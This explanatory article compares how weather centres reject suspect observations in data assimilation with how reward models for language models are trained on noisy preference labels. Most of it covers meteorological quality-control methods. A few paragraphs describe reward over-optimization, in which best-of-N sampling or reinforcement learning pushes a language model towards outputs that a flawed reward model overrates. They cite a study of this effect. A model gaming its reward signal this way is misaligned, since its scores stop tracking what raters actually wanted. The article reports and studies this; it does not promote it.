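# Rejecting outliers in weather data assimilation and in preference data for reward models

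## Weather observations, preference labels and the kinds of error in them

In data assimilation, weather centres combine new observations with a short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Reward modelling is a step in training language models in which raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate model, the reward model, to score responses in line with the raters' choices. In both procedures, some of the incoming data are wrong and nobody can inspect every item by hand. A quick way to find a suspect item is to compare it with what the existing model predicts. Weather centres have done this for decades, and developers of reward models screen raters and labels by similar means. The procedures differ considerably in what happens afterwards, because a forecast does not change the weather, while developers go on to train a language model to produce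 responses that the reward model scores highly.

### The assimilation cycle

A numerical weather forecast needs a starting state, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe. Observations alone cannot provide this state because they are unevenly spread and every instrument has some error. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps with its previous forecast, which contains information from earlier observations. ECMWF's *Earth system data assimilation* (2020) describes the process as a slight adjustment of that forecast towards the latest observations that accounts for the uncertainty in both.

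Data assimilation runs in a cycle. A forecast, called the background, runs a few hours ahead from the last estimate of the atmosphere. As observations come in, software computes the value the background predicts at each instrument's place and time and subtracts it from the reading. The difference is called the innovation. (Satellites measure radiation, not temperature, so before subtracting, the software converts the background into the radiation the satellite should have received.) The assimilation then combines the background and the observations into a new estimate, called the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

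ECMWF assimilates observations in 12-hour windows. According to the *IFS Documentation* (2026), one window runs from 09 to 21 UTC and produces the noon analysis, and the other runs from 21 to 09 UTC and produces the midnight analysis. In late 2024, each window took in more than 20 million observations (*GraphDOP*, 2024). The UK's Met Office (2025) repeats its global assimilation every six hours and its regional UK assimilation every hour.

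For a single quantity, the combination is a weighted average. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, gives the formula, which in words is:

analysis = background + w × (observation − background)

w = background variance ÷ (background variance + observation variance)

Variance here means expected squared error, so the observation gets more weight when the background is less reliable. Lorenc (2009), in *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation*, uses the example of a background of 0 with variance 3 and an observation of 3 with variance 1. The observation's weight is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the analysis is 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The variance of the analysis is 0.75, which is smaller than that of either the background or the observation.

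Minimizing a total penalty over x gives the same answer, with x²/6 as the penalty for distance from the background and (3 − x)²/2 as the penalty for distance from the observation. ECMWF's operational method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does this kind of minimization on a far larger scale. It repeatedly adjusts the starting state of a short forecast until the forecast fits the observations across the whole window, and it uses matrices of error covariances in place of the example's two variances.

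The weight does not depend on the observed value. If the observation had been 9 instead of 3, the analysis would still have moved three quarters of the way, to 6.75. This is appropriate when errors have the size and shape that the variances assume, but it works poorly when an instrument is broken. One example, from the European Space Agency (ESA) course *Intro to quality control and bias correction of observations*, is a drifting buoy that reported a pressure 10 hectopascals (hPa) too low. At a weight of 0.75, 7.5 hPa of that error would enter the analysis. Weather centres therefore reject or down-weight observations whose innovations are implausibly large given the variances.

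### From preference pairs to a reward model

Language-model developers have a less tangible quantity to estimate. For many tasks no correct answer exists to check against. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. For tasks of this kind developers collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label that records which one a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another language model. (Where software can verify an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can train on the verified result instead.)

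A reward model turns a response into a number. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single score for the prompt and response together. The link between scores and labels comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

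P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Only the difference matters. Add 100 to every score and no probability changes.

The margin is the reward model's score for the response that the rater labelled better, minus its score for the other. A margin of 0 means that the model gave the recorded label a probability of one half. At a margin of 2 the probability is 88%, and at −2, where model and label disagree, it is 12%. Training minimizes the average of the negative logarithm of this probability:

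loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(−margin))

A pair with a margin of 2 contributes 0.13 to the total and a pair with a margin of −2 contributes 2.13. Training lowers the total by shifting the scores towards the labels, most strongly on pairs where scores and labels disagree. Lambert notes that developers most commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

### Choosing outputs by their score

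The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers collect the top-scoring responses, often from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, and fine-tune the language model on them.

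Reinforcement learning goes further. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself this can carry the model a long way from where it started, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The objective is to maximize

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

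where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved. It takes responses from the trained model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving.

Lambert shows that a perfect optimizer of this objective would multiply the starting model's probability for each response by exp(score ÷ β) and rescale the results to sum to one. If one response scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when β is 1, and about 55 when β is 0.5. Points that a response gets through a mistake in the reward model raise its probability as much as points it deserves.

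### Random, systematic and gross errors

Random error varies from one datum to the next without a pattern, so averaging many data reduces it. Even good instruments have some random error. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, single out one type of radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument package, for its very low bias and small random errors, but its temperature readings still scatter a little around the truth. Preference labels scatter in a similar way when two responses are almost equally good. If raters pick the slightly better response 60% of the time, the other 40% of labels favor the worse one, even though no rater has done anything wrong. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this scatter and represents it as a small margin, about 0.4.

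Systematic error pushes in the same direction every time, so more data of the same kind will not remove it. One example is a barometer that always reads too high at an isolated weather station, where there are no nearby readings to check it against. Such stations harmed ECMWF's analyses in 1998, when the centre began to use hourly pressure reports. Since 2005 it has estimated and corrected the pressure bias at each station. A familiar example in preference labels is length bias, which Lambert lists among the known problems of the method. If raters tend to favour the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and ten times as many labels from the same raters would only reinforce this.

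A gross error is a large error caused by a fault, such as a wrong sign or a broken instrument, and it makes the observation worthless. Tavolato and Isaksen report that from March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft sent temperatures above freezing with a minus sign, so air at 15 °C entered the system as −15 °C. The annotation company Argilla found a similar problem in UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset with scores from an AI model. Some responses had the top score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. A developer who builds preference pairs from such scores may label the worse response as the better one.

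The standard statistical treatment, which Lorenc sets out, assumes that a small fraction of observations are corrupt and the rest have ordinary random errors. Neither of these examples quite fits that assumption, because the sign error recurred for three months across many aircraft and the UltraFeedback fault repeatedly produced the same contradiction. In the weather data that Tavolato and Isaksen examined, signs of gross error at a single station often meant that the station had malfunctioned and all its reports were wrong. Knowing where a datum came from can therefore be as useful as knowing how far off it is.

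### A provisional correspondence

The parts of the two procedures line up roughly as follows.

| Weather forecasting | Reward modelling | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Preference label | An observation is a measured quantity; a label is a choice between two responses |
| Station | Rater | A station measures something physical; a rater makes a judgement |
| Background | Current reward model | The background also rests on physical laws |
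| Innovation | Margin | An innovation has physical units and an expected size |
| **No counterpart** | **Selected output** | **Nothing selects the weather for its agreement with a forecast; developers select outputs by their score** |

Of the paired rows, innovation and margin match least closely. An innovation near zero means agreement and a large one in either direction is a warning, whereas a margin is a warning only when it is negative. The expected size of an innovation follows from the two variances. In the example above, its standard deviation is 2, the square root of 3 + 1. A label has only two possible values, so the size of a negative margin depends entirely on how confident the reward model was.

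In both fields, a disagreement between the data and the model is not enough to tell which is wrong. Tavolato and Isaksen say the main weakness of innovation statistics is that they mix observation errors with background errors. Similarly, a strongly negative margin may mean that the rater was careless or that the reward model learned something false. Weather forecasters can more easily identify the source of the error, because the background draws on physics and on earlier readings from many kinds of instrument. A reward model inherits general knowledge from the language model it is built on, but it learns what raters want from labels much like the one being checked, and sometimes from that label itself.

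The likeness ends at the bottom row of the table. Forecasting a deep storm does not make the storm more likely, and an error in the forecast model does not make the weather that the model gets wrong more common. But if a reward model overrates a certain kind of response, best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce more responses of that kind, because they favor high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a larger reward model in place of human raters. As they optimized harder against a smaller model, its scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

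Bad labels and outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly are different faults that need separate names and, quite possibly, separate remedies. A bad label is an error in the training data, present before any optimization. The reward model can wrongly score a selected output highly even if no label was bad, because the output may be unlike anything the raters saw. Weather centres designed their checks for bad data, assuming that large departures from the forecast are mostly rare accidents. It is unclear how far those checks still help when scores determine which outputs appear.

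## How weather centres reject or down-weight suspect observations

Weather centres put observations through a series of checks, starting with the simplest. According to Holm, ECMWF applies a preliminary check, thinning, blacklisting, comparison with the background and, last, variational quality control. Thinning discards surplus data where instruments report densely, and blacklisting removes stations with a record of bad reports. Variational quality control takes place during the analysis and lowers the weight of a doubtful observation without discarding it. ECMWF's current documentation gives the same general order, but the software can now repeat the screening as the analysis progresses, so an observation rejected early may be accepted later.

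### Range checks and the background check

A preliminary check compares each value with fixed physical limits. *Generic QC Filters*, the assimilation software manual from the US Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation (JCSDA), includes an example that keeps satellite measurements only if they correspond to temperatures between 240 and 300 K. A range check needs no forecast, and it catches a sensor that reports 0 K. It would not have caught the Chinese aircraft that sent 15 °C as −15 °C, because both temperatures are ordinary in the atmosphere.

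The background check uses a much narrower range, centred on the forecast. It rejects an observation if

(observation − background)² > α² × (observation variance + background variance)

The check adds the two variances because the innovation contains both errors, which are assumed to be independent. The number α sets the rejection limit as a multiple of the expected standard deviation. In Lorenc's example, where the expected standard deviation is 2, setting α to 5 rejects any observation that differs from the background by more than 10. If all errors were Gaussian, fewer than one correct observation in a million would fail the check.

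Tavolato and Isaksen give 5 as a typical value of α at ECMWF before 2009. For accurate surface pressure readings, the limit was about 4 hPa, or six standard deviations. The check takes very little computation and finds a large share of errors. NORDKLIM, a Nordic cooperation on climate data, reported in 2002 that comparing observations with a short-range forecast detected about 90% of the errors at Sweden's weather service.

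Sakov and Sandery (2017), in *An adaptive quality control procedure for data assimilation*, point out two weaknesses of this check. First, the cut-off is abrupt. In the example, an observation of 9.9 moves the analysis to about 7.4, while an observation of 10.1 leaves it at 0. Second, if the background is far from the truth, the check can reject most or all of the observations that would have corrected the background, so the next forecast starts from the same error.

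A centre can soften the cut-off by keeping the flagged observation but assuming it has a larger error. JCSDA's software offers this as an alternative to rejection. In the example, doubling the assumed standard deviation raises the observation variance from 1 to 4 and lowers the observation's weight from 0.75 to 0.43.

### The probability of a gross error

A fixed cut-off does not depend on how common faults are. In 1988, Lorenc and Hammon proposed calculating the probability that each observation contains a gross error. The method, which Lorenc sets out in the 2009 lecture, compares two explanations of the observed value.

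If the instrument is working, the innovation d has a Gaussian distribution whose variance is the sum of the observation and background variances. Call its density N(d). If there is a gross error, every value in the plausible range is equally likely, and the density is a constant, k. Past experience with the instrument supplies P(G), the probability of a gross error before anyone looks at the reading. Bayes' theorem combines these into

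P(G | observation) = P(G) × k ÷ [P(G) × k + (1 − P(G)) × N(d)]

The numerator is the probability of a fault that produces this reading, and the denominator adds the probability that a working instrument produces it.

In Lorenc's example, 3% of observations have gross errors, and these faulty readings are spread evenly over 50 units, which gives a density of 0.02. The innovation variance is 4, so N(d) = 0.199 × exp(−d²/8). For an observation of 7, N(d) is about 0.00044. The term for a working instrument is 0.97 × 0.00044, or about 0.00042, and the term for a fault is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. The probability of a gross error is therefore 0.0006 ÷ 0.00102, or 0.59.

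The best estimate is the background, 0, if the observation has a gross error, and 0.75 times the observation, d, if it doesn't. The posterior mean, the average estimate given the observation, weights these two estimates by their probabilities. It equals (1 − P) × 0.75 × d, where P is the gross-error probability.

| Observation | Gross-error probability | Estimate if the observation is correct | Posterior mean |
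|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 5.25 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 6.75 | 0.1 |

The posterior mean rises at first because a larger reading, if correct, implies a larger true value. It peaks at about 3.6, for an observation near 5.6, and then returns to the background because the Gaussian density falls by ever larger factors while the flat density is constant. The Gaussian density drops by a factor of 20 between 5 and 7, and by a factor of 55 between 7 and 9. Past a certain distance, a rare fault is a more likely explanation of the reading than an extremely rare combination of ordinary errors.

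For an observation of 7, where the two explanations are almost equally probable, the best estimate depends on what the forecaster wants from it. The probability distribution for the true value has one peak at 0 and another near 5.25. The second peak is narrower and higher, so the most probable value is about 5.2, even though a gross error is more likely than not. The mean, 2.2, lies between the peaks and is less probable than either. Someone who rejects every observation with a gross-error probability above one half would choose 0. Lorenc suggests a compromise, which is to pick the largest peak and use its mean.

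The Met Office system that Lorenc describes rejects at 0.5, after comparison with the background and with neighbouring observations. If the background were the only comparison, this rule would put the limit in the example at 6.8, or 3.4 expected standard deviations. JCSDA's default threshold of 0.1 is stricter and would lower the limit to 5.4. So for a single observation, the Bayesian check is also a cut-off, but its position follows from the fault rate and the assumed distribution of faulty values.

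JCSDA suggests setting k to one divided by the range of values that the climate allows. The *Bayesian buddy check* in marine-qc, a software package for marine reports, instead divides one by the number of possible readings. If temperatures come in steps of 0.1 °C and the allowed range is 16 °C wide, a faulty thermometer could report any of 161 values, each with a probability of 1/161.

The prior fault rate matters most for accurate instruments. If the observation variance in the example were 0.25 instead of 1, the narrower Gaussian would lower the 50% limit from 6.8 to 6.2, so some readings would be rejected that would have been accepted from a less accurate instrument. Lorenc warns of this with weather ships, whose observations are unusually accurate, and recommends also allowing for their greater reliability. In the example, lowering the prior fault rate from 3% to 1% would raise the limit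 back to 6.7.

A fault can also affect everything in a report. If a ship transmits the wrong position, its pressure, temperature and wind may all look slightly odd, though none is bad enough to reject on its own. JCSDA's software therefore combines the gross-error probabilities of the elements into a probability that the whole report is faulty, and uses that to update the probability for each element.

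### Support from neighbouring observations

Comparing an observation with its neighbours helps to tell a broken instrument from a bad forecast. Suppose a second instrument at the same place also reads 7, with the same variances and fault rate as the first. The probability that the first reading is a gross error then falls from 0.59 to about 0.01, because two faulty instruments would be unlikely to agree by chance, while a single forecast error would explain both readings.

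This calculation assumes that the instruments fail independently. If both came from the group of aircraft with the sign error, their agreement would be only weak evidence that they were right.

Unlike in the background check, the decision on each observation in a neighbour check depends on the decisions on the others. A correct observation can prevent its neighbour from being rejected, and a faulty one can make its neighbour look suspect. Lorenc gives an example from a 1993 paper by Ingleby and Lorenc, with two observations, at −6 and −8, that each have a 4% prior probability of gross error. The most likely combination is that both are correct, but a system that judges each observation by its own probability keeps the first and rejects the second, which is an unlikely combination. Rechecking the observations one at a time does not find the best answer either.

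Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 45% chance that two observations are both correct, a 35% chance that both are wrong, a 19% chance that only the first is correct and a 1% chance that only the second is. The first observation then has a 64% chance of being correct and the second 46%. Judging each observation separately means keeping the first and rejecting the second, although that combination has only a 19% chance of being right. If the system instead starts with both rejected and changes one decision at a time, accepting only the first lowers the probability from 35% to 19%, and accepting only the second lowers it to 1%. It therefore makes neither change and never reaches the most probable combination, in which both are accepted.

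Comparing every combination would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with each observation and passes a million at 20 observations, so practical systems use approximations. Lorenc lists several, including running preliminary checks and repeating them in light of the first decisions, and settling the easiest cases first. A simpler method, in marine-qc's *Overview of QC functions for grouped reports*, compares a report with the average of its neighbours and adjusts the permitted difference for how many neighbours there are and how close they are.

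### Quality control during the analysis

Variational quality control does not require a final verdict before the analysis begins. In a variational analysis, the penalty for distance from an observation is the negative logarithm of the assumed error distribution. A Gaussian distribution gives the usual quadratic penalty. ECMWF's earlier scheme replaced it with a mixture, known as "Gaussian plus flat":

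density = (1 − A) × Gaussian + A × flat density

where A is the prior probability of a gross error. These are the ingredients of the Bayesian check again, but the comparison is now with the developing analysis. Andersson and Järvinen (1999), in *Variational quality control*, describe how the scheme recalculated each gross-error probability at every iteration and smoothly lowered the observation's weight as the probability rose. All observations take part at the same time. If several stations report a deeper storm than the forecast contains, they can pull the analysis towards them together, and as their departures from it shrink, their weights recover.

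The mixture can make the penalty hard to minimize by giving it more than one minimum. For the observation of 7, the two probability peaks become minima of the penalty at 0 and about 5.2, and a minimization that starts from the background stops at 0. One remedy in Lorenc's lecture is to run about 20 iterations with ordinary Gaussian penalties first. In the example, this moves the analysis to 5.25, only 1.75 from the observation, so the observation keeps nearly all its weight when the quality control begins.

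The same remedy would be harmful with a lone observation of 9. The Gaussian iterations would move the analysis to 6.75, where the observation would look acceptable too, even though its gross-error probability relative to the background is 0.99. In a dense network, other observations would limit how far the analysis moved, but over an empty ocean there may be none. Cases like this explain why, as Holm says, variational quality control does not replace the earlier checks.

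### How hard an outlier can pull

The assumed error distribution determines an observation's influence, which is the slope of its penalty. The table gives the influence under three error distributions at increasing departures from the current estimate, measured in standard deviations of observation error. The mixture again has a 3% fault rate and a flat density of 0.02.

| Error model | Departure 1 | Departure 2 | Departure 4 | Departure 6 |
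|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Huber norm, transition point 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian plus flat | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Under the Gaussian model, an observation's influence grows without limit as its deviation increases, so a single absurd reading can ruin an analysis. Under the Gaussian-plus-flat model, influence rises at first, then falls towards zero. The Huber norm is between the two, because an outlier's influence stays constant beyond the transition point.

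For an observation of 9 and a background of 0, the Gaussian estimate is 6.75, the posterior mean of the mixture is 0.1, and the Huber estimate is 3. At 3, the background's pull, which is one third of the estimate's distance from the background, balances the observation's constant pull of 1. Every observation above 4 gives the same Huber estimate, so raising the reading from 9 to 900 would not change it.

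If u is the departure in standard deviations and c is the transition point, the Huber penalty is

ρ(u) = u² for |u| ≤ c

ρ(u) = 2c|u| − c² for |u| > c

and the analysis minimizes half of this, as it does with the ordinary quadratic. The two parts meet at c with the same height and the same slope. Tavolato and Isaksen define an observation's weight as its Huber penalty divided by its Gaussian one:

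weight = (2c|u| − c²) ÷ u² for |u| > c

With a transition point of 1, the Huber norm gives a departure of 6 a penalty of 11 instead of 36, so the observation keeps a weight of about 0.31. The ratio of the slopes is smaller, at 1 to 6, or about 0.17. Tavolato and Isaksen apply the penalty ratio to the slope as well, so in their system the observation pulls with a force of 0.31 × 6, or about 1.8. This is more than the 1 that the pure Huber norm would give, but the pull stays below twice the transition point however large the departure.

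Tavolato and Isaksen base their case for the Huber norm on the distribution of real innovations. They plotted the number of innovations of each size in 18 months of ECMWF data on a logarithmic scale, where a flat distribution of gross errors would appear as level tails. For almost all instrument types, the tails sloped down in nearly straight lines, as they would under a Huber distribution. Larger innovations were steadily rarer, so the readings were still related to the background and not scattered at random. One reason may be that automated stations have eliminated many human errors, such as swapped digits. The evidence is indirect, and Tavolato and Isaksen acknowledge that a good fit to innovations does not prove that observation errors follow a Huber distribution.

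ECMWF adopted the Huber norm in September 2009 for most measurements of temperature, wind and pressure from stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. It kept the older model at first for satellite data and humidity. Transition points differ between instruments and may differ between the two sides of the distribution. For radiosonde temperatures in the stratosphere, they are 1.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right. ECMWF also reduced the assumed observation errors, on average to 80% of their former values, because they now described only the centre of the data and not the outliers.

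Because outliers now had limited influence on the analysis, the limit for the background check could be raised from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. The share of pressure readings from land stations that the check rejected fell from 0.58% to 0.19%, while the share kept at less than a quarter of their full weight rose from 0.11% to 0.42%. The wider limit mattered most in severe storms, where the forecast was sometimes badly wrong and the readings rejected under the old limit were right.

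ECMWF's method calculates Huber weights, solves an ordinary quadratic problem with them, and updates the weights between rounds. *Robust data assimilation using L1 and Huber norms* (Rao, Sandu and colleagues, 2015) instead puts the Huber penalty directly into the function that the analysis minimizes. The paper also tests a penalty that is linear throughout. In experiments with two simplified models, the new methods outperformed traditional ones when the data contained outliers.

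Limiting the influence of each observation gives little protection against an error that repeats. In one ECMWF test, an isolated Antarctic station had a constant pressure bias of 18 hPa. Each report had little weight, but together the hourly reports pulled the background about 8 hPa towards the wrong value.

### Tolerances that vary with the weather

All these methods depend on estimating well how wrong the background is likely to be. A short-range forecast may be very accurate in settled weather and far off near a developing storm. Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000), in *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, observe that a check based on long-term average errors tends to enforce those averages. When the weather is more variable than usual, it discards the observations that would have shown the greater variability.

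Their method, which they built into a NASA assimilation system, uses the background check only to mark suspects, at a tolerance of two standard deviations. The remaining observations then serve as witnesses:

1. From the unsuspected observations nearby, the software predicts what each suspect's innovation should be.
2. It measures how variable those neighbours are compared with the assumed statistics, and widens or narrows the tolerance accordingly.
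3. It readmits every suspect that lies within three of the adjusted standard deviations of its prediction.
4. It repeats the process with the readmitted observations as new neighbours, until no more suspects pass.

In formula, a suspect passes if

|innovation − prediction| < 3 × s × (standard deviation of the prediction error)

where s² is, roughly, the average squared innovation of the neighbours divided by its expected value. If they vary twice as much as expected, s is 2 and the tolerance doubles.

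Dee and colleagues tested adaptive tolerances on a row of 32 artificial observations. None had a gross error, but their innovations (differences from the forecast) were twice as noisy as the system assumed and also had a smooth offset, as might happen when a forecast misjudges a whole region. A version with fixed tolerances rejected many of the observations, while the adaptive version widened its tolerances over three rounds and accepted all 32.

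In routine use in January 2000, the background check marked 9.4% of pressure readings from surface stations as suspect, but the neighbour check rejected only 1.2%. For aircraft winds, the figures were 8.2% and 1.7%. The final decisions depended little on the background check's tolerance. In one storm, Dee and colleagues raised it from two standard deviations to three. This cut the initial suspects at one analysis time from 57 to 10 but changed none of the final decisions.

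Only observations that are not already suspect can widen the tolerance. Otherwise a few extreme errors could widen it enough to pass the check. But if every observation in an area starts out as suspect, the method rejects them all, because there are no trusted neighbours to check them against. Dee and colleagues note that this can happen when only a few isolated instruments observe an extreme event.

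An ensemble offers another way to estimate the background's uncertainty. ECMWF runs a set of parallel assimilations with slightly different observations and model settings, and where the resulting forecasts disagree, the background is probably less reliable. Bormann and Bonavita (2014), in *Situation-dependent estimates of background errors in radiance space*, tested the spread of 25 such forecasts as a basis for checking satellite data. They fitted the relationship

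innovation variance ≈ b × ensemble variance + observation variance

If the ensemble had the right spread, b would be 1. For many satellite channels it was larger, so the forecasts were too similar. Bormann and Bonavita therefore scaled up the spread, using factors from the previous five days of data in each of three latitude bands, and added a safety margin. Together with retuned limits, this let the system use more observations.

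However, estimates of the scaling are uncertain. Those based on radiosondes were typically two to three times as large as those based on a satellite temperature sounder. The ensemble's spread can also be too small in the unusual conditions where a flexible tolerance is most useful. It was much too small for several days in January 2012, during a sudden warming of the stratosphere.

Sakov and Sandery use the background's estimated uncertainty to cap an observation's effect. Their method increases the assumed observation error as the innovation grows, so that the change it makes to the analysis is

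change = σ_b² × d ÷ √[(σ_b² + σ_o²)² + (σ_b × d ÷ K)²]

where σ_b² and σ_o² are the background and observation variances. For a small innovation the last term hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted average. For a very large one the change approaches K × σ_b. In the running example with K = 2, an observation of 9 moves the analysis by 3.1, and no observation can move it by more than 3.5. When the background becomes less certain, the cap rises.

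They compared the adaptive method with a background check in a simplified atmosphere of 40 variables. When all errors were ordinary, the background check did harm at limits tighter than about four standard deviations, because it rejected the most surprising observations, which were also the most useful. With plentiful data and rare outliers, it worked slightly better than the adaptive method, since discarding a bad reading did almost no harm. With sparse data, the background check lost track of the true state in all but one run, while the adaptive method remained stable at suitable settings.

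A year-long test in a realistic ocean model gave more mixed results. Forecasts fitted the observations slightly better for sea level and surface temperature, but slightly worse for temperature below the surface. The method's benefit was clearer in practice. Sakov and Sandery report that Australia's operational ocean system had routinely rejected subsurface readings where the model was far off, which left long-term systematic errors in place. The adaptive method made those readings usable.

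### Screening without a background

Some AI-based weather systems screen observations without explicitly comparing them with a forecast. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one neural network produces the analysis and another the forecast. Before satellite measurements reach the first network, a range check removes any that correspond to temperatures outside 50 to 350 K. The software then estimates a mean and standard deviation in each of three latitude zones, using a method that gives extreme values little weight. It discards satellite measurements more than six standard deviations from the mean and other observations more than four. The satellite limit is wider because clouds make those measurements vary widely.

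Comparing a reading with the usual conditions across a broad zone is practical because the software does not have to convert a forecast into instrument readings. But this check does not account for the weather expected at that place and time. If pressures in a zone have a standard deviation of 10 hPa, a limit of four standard deviations would admit anything within 40 hPa of the mean. That would include most reports from a buoy that reads 10 hPa too low, which a background check with a limit of 4 hPa would normally catch.

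Any finer weighting happens inside the network, which has learned from past data how to combine the background with the observations that pass screening. Part of that training compares the network's output with direct measurements, using a loss proportional to the absolute error. This loss has a constant slope, like the tail of the Huber norm, so one bad measurement has limited influence on training. Xu and colleagues report that forecasts from FuXiWeather2 beat those from ECMWF's high-resolution system on 91% of the measures they evaluated. This suggests that light screening is compatible with good forecasts, but it does not show how much the screening contributed.

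### What each check assumes

The checks rest on different assumptions, so they fail in different circumstances. They all assume, though weather centres rarely need to say so, that passing a check does not make an error more frequent.

| Check | Main assumptions | A case where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Faulty values lie outside physical limits | A sign error turns 15 °C into −15 °C |
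| Background check | The background is close to the truth, and both variances are about right | The forecast misses a storm |
| Bayesian gross-error check | The fault rate is known, and faulty values have no relation to the truth | A fault shifts every reading by the same amount |
| Neighbour check | Nearby conditions are similar, and instruments fail independently | Several instruments share a fault, or an observation has no neighbours |
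| Gaussian plus flat | Distant outliers contain no information, and the minimization finds the right valley | A correct reading lies far from a poor forecast |
| Huber norm | Errors are independent, and earlier steps have removed biases | An isolated station repeats the same error every hour |
| Ensemble-based tolerance | Forecasts disagree where the background is unreliable | All the forecasts make the same mistake |
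| FuXiWeather2's statistical screen | Correct readings lie within the normal spread of their latitude zone | A wrong reading is ordinary for the zone, or a correct one is exceptional |

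## What happened when the rejected observations were right

A check that rejects outliers does little harm if most outliers are faults. ECMWF had relied on that assumption for years when Tavolato and Isaksen tested it on 18 months of innovations from 2006 and 2007. They needed a long record because outliers are rare. Their samples ranged from about 79,000 wind readings from buoys to nearly 29 million pressure readings from land stations in the Northern Hemisphere.

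### The shape of the tails

The expected number of large departures from the forecast depends on the assumed error distribution. If outliers are gross errors unrelated to the weather, a departure of 8 standard deviations should be about as common as one of 5. It should be about 300 million times rarer under a Gaussian distribution, and about 20 times rarer under a Huber distribution with a transition point of 1.

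After Tavolato and Isaksen left out sources with a known record of bad data, the Huber distribution fit the remaining data closely, so they concluded that most outliers carry some information about the atmosphere.

Among radiosonde temperatures that had passed ECMWF's old quality control, the innovations looked nearly Gaussian because the checks had already removed the tails. If ECMWF had examined only these accepted data, it could easily have missed the tails and taken its Gaussian assumption to be confirmed.

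The clearest exception was the group of Chinese aircraft with the sign error. Their data gave the negative side of the distribution an almost flat tail, while reports from North American aircraft in the same months had no such tail. A reversed sign produces an error of twice the temperature, so the error ranged from almost nothing to tens of degrees, depending on how warm the air was. These were gross errors of the kind the old scheme assumed, but they came from one identifiable source, which a centre can blacklist.

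Another irregularity appeared in pressure readings from land stations in the Northern Hemisphere, which showed a hump between 5 and 10 standard deviations on the positive side. Many of the readings in the hump came from stations in Alpine valleys. The forecast model's terrain was too coarse to include small valleys, so its ground was higher than the real stations. This mismatch between a correct observation and what the model can represent is called a representativeness error. ECMWF sensibly rejects these readings even though they are correct.

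The study's Huber distribution was partly guaranteed to fit better than a plain Gaussian, because it becomes a Gaussian when its transition points are large. The comparison with the "Gaussian plus flat" mixture is more informative. Tavolato and Isaksen also say that adding Gaussians together does not produce a Huber distribution, and they rule this out as the cause of the heavy tails. That holds for a sum of a few Gaussians, but if the variance changes continuously from case to case and follows an exponential distribution, the result has exactly exponential tails. The heavy tails may therefore come partly from forecasts being more accurate on some days than on others.

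An instrument that reads 9 too high gives the same innovation (observation minus forecast) as a forecast that is 9 too low, and more data would not remove this ambiguity. Tavolato and Isaksen assumed that forecast errors were Gaussian, so they attributed the heavy tails to observation errors. If the tails came from forecast errors instead, the case against rejection is stronger, because the outlying readings were right.

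### Two storms and a failed forecast

Two violent storms, Lothar and Martin, struck France on 26 and 27 December 1999. France and Germany had a dense network of good pressure stations whose readings were consistent with one another, so there is little doubt about which data were correct.

Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, compared two analyses of the storm Martin. The first came from ERA-Interim, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It used the old checks, which rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. A hand analysis, in which a meteorologist draws the pressure map from the readings, showed that all the French readings were correct. Without the rejected readings, ERA-Interim placed the storm too far east. The second analysis used the Huber norm and gave every station at least 16% of its full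 weight. It showed a considerably deeper storm further west, in good agreement with the readings.

Other centres had similar trouble. According to Dee and colleagues, Météo-France had predicted the storms reasonably well several days ahead, but its short-range forecast had become very poor by the time Martin reached the coast. The centre's background check then excluded many crucial surface readings.

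In NASA's system, one round of rejections made the next analysis worse. When Dee and colleagues ran it with fixed tolerances, the noon analysis for 27 December showed a weak low of 989.3 hPa over the Celtic Sea. The real centre was further south-west, where the neighbour check had rejected a cluster of readings, the lowest three of which averaged 974.2 hPa. By 18 UTC the analysed low was 978.8 hPa, still 10 hPa above the average of the three lowest readings at that hour.

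With adaptive tolerances, the low at 18 UTC was 973.6 hPa, an improvement of 5.2 hPa. Most of the improvement came from the noon data. The forecast used in the 18 UTC analysis was already about 4.5 hPa deeper because it had started from a better noon analysis.

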